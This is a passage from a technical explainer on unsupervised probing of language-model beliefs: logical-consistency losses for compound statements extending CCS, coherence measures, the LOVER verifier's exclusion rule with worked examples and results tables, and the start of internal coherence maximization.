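Take two unrelated statements, P ("2 + 2 = 4") and Q ("cats are mammals"). Whatever the facts are, exactly one of four combinations holds: "P and Q", "P and not-Q", "not-P and Q" or "not-P and not-Q". Their probabilities should therefore add up to one, and a new loss term penalises a probe when they don't:

four-way loss = [p(P and Q) + p(P and not-Q) + p(not-P and Q) + p(not-P and not-Q) − 1]²

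Hänni and colleagues also offer an alternative that brings in the simple statements. P can be true in two ways, with Q or without it, so its probability should be the sum of those two. The same goes for not-P:

splitting loss = [p(P) − p(P and Q) − p(P and not-Q)]² + [p(not-P) − p(not-P and Q) − p(not-P and not-Q)]²

If a probe gives P a probability of 0.9, "P and Q" 0.7 and "P and not-Q" 0.1, the first bracket is 0.9 − (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the loss.

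They consider the splitting rules stricter, since adding the two together gives the four-way rule. This derivation works only if the probe also obeys the negation rule. A probe that gives every sentence a probability of 0 satisfies both splitting rules, but its probabilities for the four combinations add up to 0 instead of 1.

"Or" has a rule as well:

p(P or Q) = p(P) + p(Q) − p(P and Q)

In logic, constraints on "or" add nothing to those on "not" and "and", because "P or Q" means the same as the negation of "not-P and not-Q". But a probe reads activations that the model computes from particular wordings, so it can satisfy every rule about "and" and still get sentences with "or" wrong.

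### Defining truth by its relations

Soon afterwards, *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (Hänni, 2023) set out the general idea behind these rules. It resembles Ramsification, a philosophical method for giving meaning to the new terms of a theory. Suppose a theory consists of the sentences "Electrons have charge", "Things with charge tickle you" and "Electrons cause lightning". Someone who knows neither "electron" nor "charge" can look for the pair of meanings that makes the most of these sentences true. CCS does this with a very short theory of truth, in which a statement's truth value is one minus that of its negation and one of the two is close to 1, and rules for "and" extend that theory.

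Hänni sees two difficulties with Ramsification. It isn't clear which meanings one may choose from, and some contorted meaning will probably always fit. Hänni suggests choosing only among the features that a trained model has learned, because the model presumably uses them for something. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems imply that "contains the letter k", a contorted meaning, fits the CCS theory perfectly, so only the restriction to learned features can exclude it. But linear probes can detect even XORs for which a model has no evident use, so the restriction may exclude less than Hänni hoped, and a longer theory may be needed.

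The theory could also contain rules of inference. Modus ponens says that Q follows from P and "if P then Q". Hänni reads this as saying that P, "if P then Q" and not-Q cannot all be true. A loss term can express it as a product that is zero whenever one of the three is false:

modus ponens loss = [p(P) · p(if P then Q) · (1 − p(Q))]²

Hänni was unsure how to extend such a rule to values between 0 and 1, and the product does fail there. Let P be "the first coin lands heads" and Q be "the second coin lands heads", where both coins are fair, and let "if P then Q" mean "not-P or Q". The correct probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, but the product is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19, so the loss penalises a coherent set of probabilities for being uncertain. Probability theory requires only that p(Q) be at least p(P) + p(if P then Q) − 1, which is 0.25 here. A loss that penalised p(Q) only for falling below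 this bound would avoid the problem.

If truth values are probabilities, modus ponens needs no separate term. Hänni cites a theorem that reduces coherence to three conditions: the splitting rule holds for every pair of sentences, every tautology has probability 1, and every contradiction has probability 0.

### Doing without the confidence term

These rules were originally meant to get rid of the confidence term, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. A probe for what a model believes should give "My next coin toss will land heads" a probability of 0.5. Without the confidence term, however, a probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement has zero loss. The compound rules penalise this probe because its probabilities for the four combinations add up to 2 instead of 1. No other constant works, because the negation rule requires 0.5 and the four-way rule requires 0.25.

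Burns agreed in a comment on the proposal that the confidence term was not quite right. He first doubted that rules for "and" and "or" could replace it, but later thought the idea had a reasonable chance of working.

The geometry of coherent probabilities gives some support to the original doubt. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, define the incoherence of a set of probabilities q as its distance from the nearest coherent set p:

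incoherence(q) = minimum over coherent p of Σ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far apart two probabilities are. For a statement and its negation, with ℓ(p, q) = 2(p − q)², the total distance to the nearest coherent probabilities equals the CCS consistency loss. The nearest coherent probability for the statement is the average that CCS already uses as its verdict.

The coherent sets of probabilities for P, Q and "P and Q" fill a tetrahedron whose corners are the four possible combinations of truth values: (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The centre, (½, ½, ¼), is therefore coherent too. So a probe can obey all the rules without distinguishing true statements from false ones, by giving ½ to every simple statement and ¼ to every statement with "and". It only has to detect the form of the sentence, which is surely easy to read from the activations.

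Normalising each form of sentence separately would prevent this, because a linear probe would then have the same average score, before squeezing, on simple and compound sentences, and so could not assign a different constant to each. Hänni and colleagues suspected that normalisation might make no sense for plain statements and hoped the method would work without it. If normalisation does make no sense there, the method still needs the confidence term or something like it.

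Hess and Levine discuss what that something could be. One option is to penalise uncertainty directly, measuring it by the highest entropy of any probability distribution that matches the probe's verdicts. Another is to measure incoherence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between probabilities, and rely on noise to favour confidence. If random noise with standard deviation S affects the probe's score before squeezing, the expected incoherence of a statement and its negation is about S²p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.125S² at p = 0.5 but only 0.024S² at p = 0.95. Noise adds less incoherence to confident verdicts, so this loss favours confidence without a separate term. It would still have the original problem with coin tosses, though perhaps in a milder form.

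### How many labellings survive

If each proposition is judged either true or false, we can count exactly what the rules exclude. P and Q have four possible combinations of truth values, and the meaning of any proposition built from them with "not", "and", "or" and "if" depends only on which of these combinations make it true. This gives 2⁴ = 16 propositions with different meanings, including one that is always true and one that is always false. They form eight pairs, each a proposition and its negation.

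A labelling marks each of the 16 as true or false, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 labellings. The negation rule allows one free choice per pair and leaves 2⁸ = 256. Full coherence leaves only four. The four combinations exclude one another and one of them must hold, so a coherent labelling marks exactly one as true, and this choice settles the other propositions:

| Combination marked true | P | Q | P and Q | P or Q | If P then Q |
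|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | true | true | true | true | true |
| P and not-Q | true | false | false | true | false |
| not-P and Q | false | true | false | true | true |
| not-P and not-Q | false | false | false | false | true |

The gap widens quickly as statements are added. Three unrelated statements generate 256 propositions, which form 128 pairs of a proposition and its negation. The negation rule allows 2¹²⁸ labellings, about 3 × 10³⁸, while coherence allows eight.

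The rules are less powerful than these numbers make them look, because four is also the number of ways to label P and Q alone, and eight is the number of ways to label three statements. Coherence allows every labelling of the basic statements and only fixes the labels of the compound statements that follow from it. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem therefore has a counterpart here. Any rule for labelling the basic statements, such as the one about the letter "k", can be extended to the compound statements by truth table, and the resulting labels satisfy every coherence rule above.

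Related statements rule out slightly more labellings. If P is "Paris is in France" and Q is "Paris is in Europe", P can't be true while Q is false, so three of the four labellings remain. But a researcher who adds this rule is supplying knowledge of geography, which amounts to a weak label.

A distractor satisfies the coherence rules if the model represents both the distractor and the values that compound statements would have if the distractor were truth. The rules therefore help only to the extent that models don't represent those values.

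### Which distractors fail

A probe that follows the random words clearly fails these constraints. Suppose the compound questions also get "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probe then labels P, Q and "P and Q" true or false independently. Four of the eight equally likely outcomes satisfy the "and" rule, so the probe breaks it half the time. Its average loss on the splitting rule for P is 1, whereas a probe that tracks truth without error has a loss of 0. Under plain CCS, both probes can have a loss of 0.

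A topic feature such as "everything in this text is about animals" is harder to exclude. It obeys the "and" rule because a compound is entirely about animals exactly when both its parts are. If an appended "No" expresses negation, the combination of topic and answer also obeys the negation rule, as the combination of "Shed" and answer did.

The topic feature fails once "not" is inside the sentence. "Cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" are both about animals, so the feature marks them the same way. The splitting rule requires this kind of negation, because "P and not-Q" cannot be written with an appended "No". For two statements about animals, the feature marks P, "P and Q" and "P and not-Q" all as true, so the rule would require 1 = 1 + 1. A feature like this could satisfy the rule only if the model encoded whether the topic and the "not" match in each part of the sentence, and then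 combined the results. Marks's results suggest that models may encode such matches for simple sentences, but whether they do so for each part of a compound sentence is unknown.

Pleasantness, the distractor that CCS found in COPA, is harder still because it often reverses with "not": going hungry is unpleasant, and not going hungry is pleasant. Suppose the pleasantness of a compound is simply the average of its parts, and score each part 1 if it is pleasant and 0 if it is not:

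| First part | Second part | Average | What "and" requires | What "or" requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | false | true |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | false | true |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false |

A probe that labels a sentence true when its score is above 0.75 correctly classifies every simple sentence and every sentence with "and". It therefore passes the four-way rule and the splitting rules, even though it doesn't track truth. It fails only on "or", where a score of 0.5 has to count as true, so no single threshold works for both words. A researcher who wants to exclude features that merely add up over a sentence needs an explicit rule for "or", even though the rule is logically redundant.

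### Which end of the direction means "true"

A rule for "and" can settle which end of a CCS direction means "true", because the rule treats "true" and "false" differently. Suppose we swap every verdict of a probe that is always correct. If P and Q are both true, the swapped probe labels P, Q and "P and Q" false, which is consistent with the rule. If both are false, it labels all three true, which is also consistent. But if only one is true, it labels "P and Q" true and one of its parts false, which breaks the rule.

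The sum rules also detect this error. Swapping turns four probabilities that add up to 1 into four that add up to 3, which gives a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4.

Burns and colleagues sketch a label-free method that relies on this asymmetry. When CCS puts two statements into different groups, joining them with "and" gives a sentence that falls into the false group, and joining them with "or" gives one that falls into the true group. They say this works in principle, provided that the model can handle conjunctions.

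Choosing the orientation requires much less of the model than training on compound statements does, because it is a single yes-or-no choice. If the probe sorted only 60% of such "and" sentences correctly and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 of them would choose the right orientation about 98% of the time. But the errors may not be independent. If the word "and" itself shifts the activations along the direction, all the compound sentences could fall on the same side whether or not they are true. Comparing the "and" sentences with "or" sentences made from the same parts would reveal a shift that affects both.

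Labeling one obviously true statement would also fix the orientation. Hänni and colleagues suggest adding a few such labels to CCS anyway. The method would then no longer be strictly label-free, but labels for statements like "1 + 1 = 2" are uncontroversial.

### Coherent characters pass every rule

Each of the four remaining labellings is a possible set of beliefs about P and Q. One matches the facts. The other three are wrong about P, Q or both, but they are logically consistent, so adding more rules of logic would not rule them out. For example, Alice the anti-capitalist can consistently deny that a text is about a company, deny every "and" sentence that says it is, and accept every "or" sentence whose other half she believes.

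Hänni and colleagues raised this worry themselves, noting that a probe might recover the beliefs of a particular person, a simulated AI system or the scientific consensus. In the later framework, Hänni notes a similar problem with finding preferences. One could look for a model's utilities by finding a feature that obeys the axioms of expected utility, but the expected value of any quantity obeys many of the same relations.

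Dropping the confidence term allows more candidates. The tetrahedron of coherent probabilities contains every mixture of its corners, so a blend of several characters' beliefs is also coherent. Suppose that of ten people, four believe both P and Q, two believe only P, one believes only Q and three believe neither. The share who believe P is 0.6, which equals the 0.4 who believe "P and Q" plus the 0.2 who believe "P and not-Q". The shares obey all the rules as long as each person is coherent. A feature that tracks the share of people who would agree with a statement therefore meets the coherence constraints, and it is one of the features people most want to exclude.

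Majority opinion can be incoherent. If one person believes both P and Q, a second only P and a third only Q, then a majority believes P and a majority believes Q, but only one of the three believes "P and Q". Requiring coherence can also exclude characters who contradict themselves.

In practice, the rules might favour the model's own knowledge for a different reason. A model may routinely work out whether "P and Q" is true, but work out what Alice would think of it only when the text calls for it. The feature that tracks her beliefs would then break the rules, even though her beliefs are coherent in principle. Nobody seems to have tested whether features for a persona's beliefs extend to compound statements less well than features for the model's own knowledge.

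### Do models represent the truth of compound statements?

All of these rules assume that the activations represent whether compound statements are true. Burns thought this assumption was the main practical problem. He worried that the open models of early 2023 might be so bad at "and" and "or" that a linear probe would not reach high accuracy on such sentences, though he thought someone should definitely try.

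The probe does not have to be very accurate. Suppose it is always right about P but wrong about each "and" sentence with probability e, independently, and P is true half the time. Its average loss on the splitting rule for P is then 2e. With a 20% error rate, its loss is 0.4, well below the random-word probe's loss of 1. The two losses are equal only when the error rate reaches 50%. Systematic errors are more of a danger, such as a truth direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not".

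That reversal does occur. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, found that true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and along another when they are negated. They explain this with two directions. One tracks truth, and the other tracks whether the statement would be true without its "not", so it reverses for negated statements. The two agree on every affirmative statement, so a probe trained only on these learns a mixture of the two and can fail on negated ones.

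Schouten and Bloem recovered this structure in Llama-2 with their variant of CCS. They took sentences that place a city in the right or wrong country, with and without "not", and contrasted all four versions with one another. The strongest direction separated true sentences from false ones, the next tracked whether the sentence would be true with any "not" removed, and the third tracked whether it contained "not". So when the contrasts include negation inside the sentence, the strongest direction can be truth.

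Whether the truth direction carries over to negation depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes with labels on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
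| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Their criterion was lenient, though. They counted a success whenever the AUROC exceeded 0.5. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

The results also depend on which layer the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones almost every time, with an AUROC near 0. From the middle layers on, they ranked them correctly. The direction that reverses with "not" is stronger in the early layers, the two directions are about equally strong at layer 12, and the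 general truth direction is stronger after that. Bao and colleagues read the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, so some of the failures in their table may come from the choice of layer rather than the model.

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B carried over to statements with "and" and "or" on all six topics, but did notably worse on "or" than on "and" for three of them. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes for simple statements carried over well to "and" at layer 25, but they did not test "or". These results seem to support the compound rules, and they are evidence against Burns's worry for models only slightly newer than those he had in mind.

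However, good AUROC on compounds is weaker evidence than it seems. The averages in the table above have a perfect AUROC on both "and" and "or", because true "and" sentences score 1 and false ones at most 0.5, while true "or" sentences score at least 0.5 and false ones 0. A model that only added up the truth of the parts, without working out what "and" or "or" does to them, would produce the same result. The compound losses require more, because they compare scores across sentences on a common scale. A better test would take pairs with one true and one false part and check whether the probe scores "P or Q" high and "P and Q" low.

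Poulis and colleagues' counting experiments suggest that this concern is realistic. Probes for simple statements still worked on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which is true only if both cities are in France, but they did much worse when the list had five cities. Even a probe trained on the two-city version reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. The model therefore encodes the answer to some extent, but along a different direction. Long compound statements may have the same problem, so short ones are safer for training.

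"If" is also ambiguous. A text that supposes P and then asserts Q may express that P implies Q, that both are true, or that Q is likely given P. Hänni points out that natural language hardly distinguishes these readings and that nobody knows which one a model represents. The framework therefore suggests applying only selected rules to selected sentences, such as the rules for "and" and "or" to statements about the heights of famous buildings.

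Some later work measures the third reading. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied CCS and other probes to a hypothesis that follows a premise, and treated the output as the probability of the hypothesis given the premise. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found that adding a premise can shift the probe's output. If the output is a conditional probability, it should obey one more rule: p(P and Q) = p(P) · p(Q given P). *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a probe's probabilities for two statements with an estimate of the conditional probability. Using a logic with a third truth value besides true and false, it computes how far the three probabilities are from the nearest coherent set. The method evaluates a model and a probe together, and does not train the probe to be coherent.

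Models also represent whether a statement about "if" is valid. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth, including logical truth, with examples such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". This result shows that truth in such sentences is not a wholly separate feature, though recognising a familiar law of logic is not the same as applying it to two arbitrary facts.

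### Has anyone trained a probe with these rules?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a CCS-style probe with the compound-statement losses. Hänni wrote in February 2023 that none of the new experiments had been run, and Hess and Levine present their more general loss as a possible application. *CCS on compound sentences* tests whether CCS is as accurate on "and" and "or" sentences as on simple ones, which is more a test of the models than of the new rules.

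The claim that the rules would exclude distractors therefore rests on the derivations above and on evidence from probes trained with labels. Those probes show that a usable direction exists, but not that training without labels would find it. CCS gives reason for caution, since its consistency term contributed less than its confidence term. However, the compound rules, unlike the negation rule, separate truth from the random words. An experiment could add them to the Banana and Shed setting and check whether CCS then finds sentiment. For cases where CCS fails, a commenter on Hänni and colleagues' post suggested training a probe with labels first as a control. If that probe also fails, a probe of that kind cannot extract the truth from the activations. If it succeeds, stronger consistency rules are worth trying.

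*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned a language model with a loss that penalises violations of logical rules between facts. The model became more consistent and more accurate, even on entities it had not seen in training. With 5–10% of the data, it also did better on unseen consequences than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. This makes it plausible that coherence carries useful information about truth. But a probe is supposed to read what the model already represents, and fine-tuning changes that. The model may have revised its beliefs to become coherent, so its answers afterwards may not reveal what it believed before.

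## Requiring that only one of several answers be right

The rules for compound statements do not constrain the basic statements unless a researcher adds facts about how they relate. Rival answers to one question are an exception, because it is clear even without solving the problem that "The total is 8" and "The total is 24" cannot both be true. Burns and colleagues listed further constraints and questions without yes-or-no answers as possible extensions of CCS. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) extended CCS to rankings, where eight items give 28 pairwise comparisons. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies exclusion to a whole set of answers at once. Its method, LOVER, trains a verifier without labels. A verifier is a classifier that scores worked solutions so that a system can choose among them.

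### The three loss terms

The language model first writes several solutions to each problem. Each starts with a different likely token and continues with the most probable token at every step. LOVER then makes a contrast pair from each solution by appending "This is a true answer." to one copy and "This is a false answer." to the other. The verifier takes the activations at the last token as input and assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two halves. It is a small neural network with two hidden layers, so it can express more features than CCS's linear probe.

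Solutions with the same final answer form a group. The total loss is the sum of three terms:

negation loss = Σ [p⁺ + p⁻ − 1]² + Σ min(p⁺, p⁻)², over all solutions

agreement loss = Σ [pᵢ⁺ − pⱼ⁺]² + Σ [pᵢ⁻ − pⱼ⁻]², over all i and j in the same group

exclusion loss = [Σ p⁺ − 1]² + H, over one randomly chosen solution from each group

The first is the CCS loss. The second requires solutions with the same answer to get the same verdict, and the third requires exactly one answer to be right.

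The logical rule that exactly one answer is right either holds or fails, so it cannot be used to detect whether a small change in the weights is an improvement. The squared sum replaces it with a penalty that changes smoothly. But three probabilities of ⅓ also add up to one, and Wang and colleagues found that the verifier drifted towards such even splits. So they added H, the entropy of the probabilities after dividing each by their total. H is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. Like the confidence term in CCS, it also penalises a verifier for being uncertain when the model is undecided.

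### One problem with five solutions

Suppose pens come in packs of three for $2, and the question is what twelve pens cost. The right answer is $8. One solution finds it, three forget about the packs and reach $24, and one divides twelve by two and reaches $6. Partway through training, the verifier might give these probabilities:

| Solution | Answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Score, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
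| 1 | $8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | $24 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | $24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 4 | $24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 5 | $6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

- **Negation.** Only solution 2 has probabilities that don't add up to one, which costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The confidence part costs 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.39, so the term is 0.40.
- **Agreement.** Solution 2 differs from solutions 3 and 4 by 0.1 on p⁺ and by 0.2 on p⁻. The squares add up to 0.10, and the formula counts each pair in both orders, so the term is 0.20.
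- **Exclusion.** If the random draw takes solution 3 from the $24 group, the probabilities add up to 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2, which costs 0.04. Their shares of the total are 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, with an entropy of 0.82. The term is 0.86.

The total is 1.46, more than half of it entropy.

LOVER can turn the scores into an answer in two ways. The "max" version takes the answer of the highest-scoring solution, here $8. The "sum" version is a weighted vote that adds up the scores in each group. Here it picks $24, because three mediocre scores add up to 1.05, while $8 has only one good score of 0.80.

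There is an older way to soften the exclusion rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat the probabilities as independent draws and take the negative logarithm of the chance that exactly one comes out true:

semantic loss = −ln Σₖ pₖ · Πⱼ≠ₖ (1 − pⱼ)

For answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that exactly one is right is 0.504 + 0.054 + 0.014 = 0.572, and the loss is 0.56. An even split between three answers has a loss of 0.81 and a fully confident choice of one answer has a loss of 0, so no separate entropy term is needed. Wang and colleagues tested a similar loss on GSM8K with Mistral-7B. With "sum", it did about as well as their own version (53.0% against 53.1%), and with "max" it did worse (46.4% against 50.4%).

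### How many labellings remain

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the ten texts from the five solutions true or false. Negation leaves 32 labellings, agreement leaves 8, and exclusion leaves 3, one for each answer. Each of the three has a total loss of zero, so the first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues still applies. For any rule that picks one of the sampled answers to each problem, every term of the loss is zero if p⁺ is 1 for solutions with that answer and 0 for the rest, and p⁻ is the opposite.

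Exclusion helps settle which end of the verifier's scale means "true". If the verifier marks one of three answers as right, reversing its verdicts marks the other two as right, which breaks the rule. With only two answers, the reversed verdicts still satisfy the rule, because exclusion between two answers is the same as negation.

When all the solutions reach the same answer, the exclusion loss reduces to (p⁺ − 1)², so training pushes the verifier to classify that answer as true. This settles the orientation even for yes-no questions, but it also turns the model's unanimous answers into labels. If every solution reaches the same wrong answer, the verifier learns to classify it as true.

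The rule also assumes that one of the sampled answers is right. Wang and colleagues checked this on GSM8K and found that ten solutions from Qwen2.5 included a right one for about 91% of the problems. The assumption holds less well for harder problems. On the longest problems in iGSM, a synthetic arithmetic dataset, LOVER chose the right answer for only 21 of 100. When every solution is wrong, the loss still rewards the verifier for marking one of them as right.

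Exclusion also fails when two answers are both right or are the same answer in different words. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) groups free-form answers together if each entails the other, which would reduce the problem of reworded answers. LOVER extracts the final answer by fixed rules, which is safer for numbers and option letters than for sentences.

### Accuracy on ordinary problems

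Wang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, iGSM, the yes-no questions of HotpotQA, and MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Their baselines were greedy decoding (one solution, generated by always choosing the most probable token), a majority vote over the solutions, and CoT-Decoding, which weights each solution by how much more probable its answer tokens are than the runners-up. They also trained the same verifier with labels. The last column below shows the average over all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

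| Method | GSM8K, Mistral | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 16.2% | 36.1% | 61.7% | 48.3% |
| Majority vote | 43.8% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 60.3% |
| CoT-Decoding (sum) | 47.8% | 71.1% | 89.8% | 60.7% |
| LOVER (max) | 50.4% | 70.6% | 83.5% | 59.1% |
| LOVER (sum) | 53.1% | 80.0% | 91.4% | 63.6% |
| Verifier with labels | 61.2% | 83.2% | 92.1% | 65.6% |

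LOVER with "sum" beat every other label-free method in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was HotpotQA on Qwen, where the majority vote scored 83.4% and LOVER scored 82.8%. The Mistral verifier also improved on the majority vote in six other reasoning tasks, by about nine points on average, though it beat CoT-Decoding by only about one point.

The "max" version tests the verifier's scores more directly, because it ignores how many solutions share an answer. On average it did slightly worse than the majority vote, and its accuracy depended heavily on the layer. On GSM8K with Mistral, it reached 50.4% at layer 20 but between 32% and 39% at the four other layers tested, all below the majority vote. The "sum" version stayed between 51.8% and 53.1% across these layers. So the weighted vote can improve accuracy even if the verifier can't reliably pick out a right solution by itself.

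### What each rule adds

Wang and colleagues removed one rule at a time on Mistral-7B. They did not train a verifier with the negation loss alone, so their results don't directly measure what the other two rules add to it.

| Rules | GSM8K, sum | GSM8K, max | MMLU-Pro, sum | MMLU-Pro, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 53.1% | 50.4% | 41.8% | 40.4% |
| Without negation | 51.8% | 34.8% | 40.1% | 37.4% |
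| Without agreement | 52.8% | 44.2% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| Without exclusion | 50.0% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 35.4% |

The agreement rule adds little except to the "max" version on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule is partly wrong, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The rule does exclude features of style. A verifier that marked solutions true for being long would often mark one solution true and another false when both reach the same answer but differ in length.

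Exclusion adds more, three to four points with "sum" and five to twelve with "max". Without it, according to Wang and colleagues, the verifier tends to give every text ending in "true answer" a probability of 1 and every text ending in "false answer" a probability of 0. These probabilities satisfy negation and agreement perfectly but don't depend on whether the solutions are correct. Normalisation prevents this failure in CCS. LOVER's published pseudocode has no normalisation step, so some of the gain from exclusion may come from preventing the same failure.

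The collapse can't be complete, though. If all solutions had equal scores, the "sum" version would be an ordinary majority vote, which scores 43.8% on GSM8K. The "sum" version without exclusion reached 50.0%, although tie-breaking might explain part of the difference. A comparison with CCS on normalised activations would show how much exclusion adds beyond normalisation. Wang and colleagues left CCS out of their baselines and describe it as limited to yes-no questions, but whether a solution is right is a yes-no question.

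### Which false candidates pass

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and its samples include Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A feature passes the exclusion rule if it marks exactly one of them as right.

| Feature | Answers it marks as true | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| A random mark on each answer | exactly one in 4 of 16 cases | a quarter of the time |
| "Shed" or "Banana" after the question | all four or none | no |
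| A remark in the prompt naming Perth | Perth | always |
| A common misconception | Sydney | always |
| The model's most frequent answer | one, unless there is a tie | always |
| Truth | Canberra | always |

If four answers are each marked true or false at random, two are marked true on average, and the average penalty [Σ p⁺ − 1]² is 2. The correct marks have a penalty of zero. The rule becomes stricter as answers are added, and with ten answers, random marking makes exactly one true only about 1% of the time.

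The planted words that misled CCS fail this constraint for a different reason. Combined with the appended "true" or "false", the word marks every answer true after "Shed" and every answer false after "Banana", so the sums are 4 and 0 rather than 1. The word could satisfy the constraint only if it corresponded to a particular answer, for example option A after "Shed" and option B after "Banana". The constraint therefore improves on negation consistency, which the original distractor satisfied without loss.

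If a cue names one answer, only that answer matches the cue, just as only one answer is right, provided that the named answer is among the samples. The same goes for the opinion of a character with a definite view, who would also judge solutions that reach the same answer alike. A professor's stated answer to a maths problem, as in the test by Canavan and colleagues, would satisfy all three rules.

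It is less clear whether the verifier could track which answer is most frequent, because it reads only one solution at a time. It could do so only if the activations for a single solution encode how likely the model is to give that answer. Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from one answer's activations whether ten sampled answers would differ widely in meaning, and the probes worked even on activations from before the model had begun to answer. How widely the answers vary is a property of the question, so it can't by itself distinguish one answer to that question from another. But the result makes it plausible that models also encode how likely each answer is, and the unanimous problems in LOVER's training data reward the verifier for using that information.

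Wang and colleagues tested none of these candidates. They did not plant a distractor, state a character's opinion, or separate out questions on which a misconception is more common than the truth. On their datasets, the right answer is often also the answer most people would give and the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a verifier could score well by tracking any of the three.

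On Qwen, LOVER solved about 26 more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems than the majority vote did. This is evidence that it does more than identify the most frequent answer, since a verifier that did only that would match the vote. But LOVER could have solved the extra problems without representing truth. Mistral's greedy solutions to GSM8K were right only 16% of the time, against 44% for the majority vote, which suggests that some of the sampled solutions are guesses with no working. A verifier that gave more weight to solutions with written-out steps would improve on the vote even if it could not tell good steps from bad ones.

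Earlier work with labels shows that allowing only one right answer can raise accuracy when something else determines which answer that is. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Adding the exactly-one loss raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. The network learned from the labels which digit was which, and the loss made it choose one digit for each unlabelled image. LOVER has no such labels, so its choices depend on which features are salient and on what the model's samples have in common.

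Without labels, making a model's beliefs more consistent may not make them more accurate. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) applied an exactly-one rule to a model's stated beliefs, along with rules for negation and inference. They then used a solver to resolve conflicts by changing beliefs at the lowest total penalty. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on three datasets, but accuracy changed by at most one point. In one case, the model was confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. The solver changed a correct belief about deltas to an incorrect one because that made the set consistent at the lowest penalty.

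## Searching for labels that predict one another

The exclusion rule relates the answers to one problem but does not connect different problems. If each of 1,000 maths problems has one right and one wrong solution, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings obey the rule, and it cannot distinguish between them. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) ranks such labellings by how well a language model can predict each label from all the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues explain in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that this favours sets of labels that reflect a single concept, as the model understands it. ICM uses the probabilities that a base model, which has only learned to continue text, gives to the words "True" and "False", so it needs no probe.

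### How ICM scores a labelling

Each example xᵢ in a dataset D is a question with a proposed answer, and yᵢ is its label. To find out how predictable yᵢ is, ICM puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt, adds xᵢ at the end, and reads the probability of yᵢ as the next word. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

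A label that the model predicts with certainty contributes zero, and less predictable labels contribute negative numbers.

Labelling everything "True" would do well on this measure, because a model that has just read a hundred examples labelled "True" will expect another one. The full score therefore subtracts I(D), the number of contradictions between labels:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

ICM's logical rules are simple. For maths problems, it uses only half of the exclusion rule, namely that at most one of several different answers can be right. For Alpaca, where each example claims that one chatbot reply is better than another, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

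*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* starts with α = 50 and sometimes lowers it to 20 or 30. At 50, the penalty for contradictions is tiny. The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.50 to 0.52 roughly offsets that. Maximising the score still left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

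### The search

There are far too many labellings to score them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
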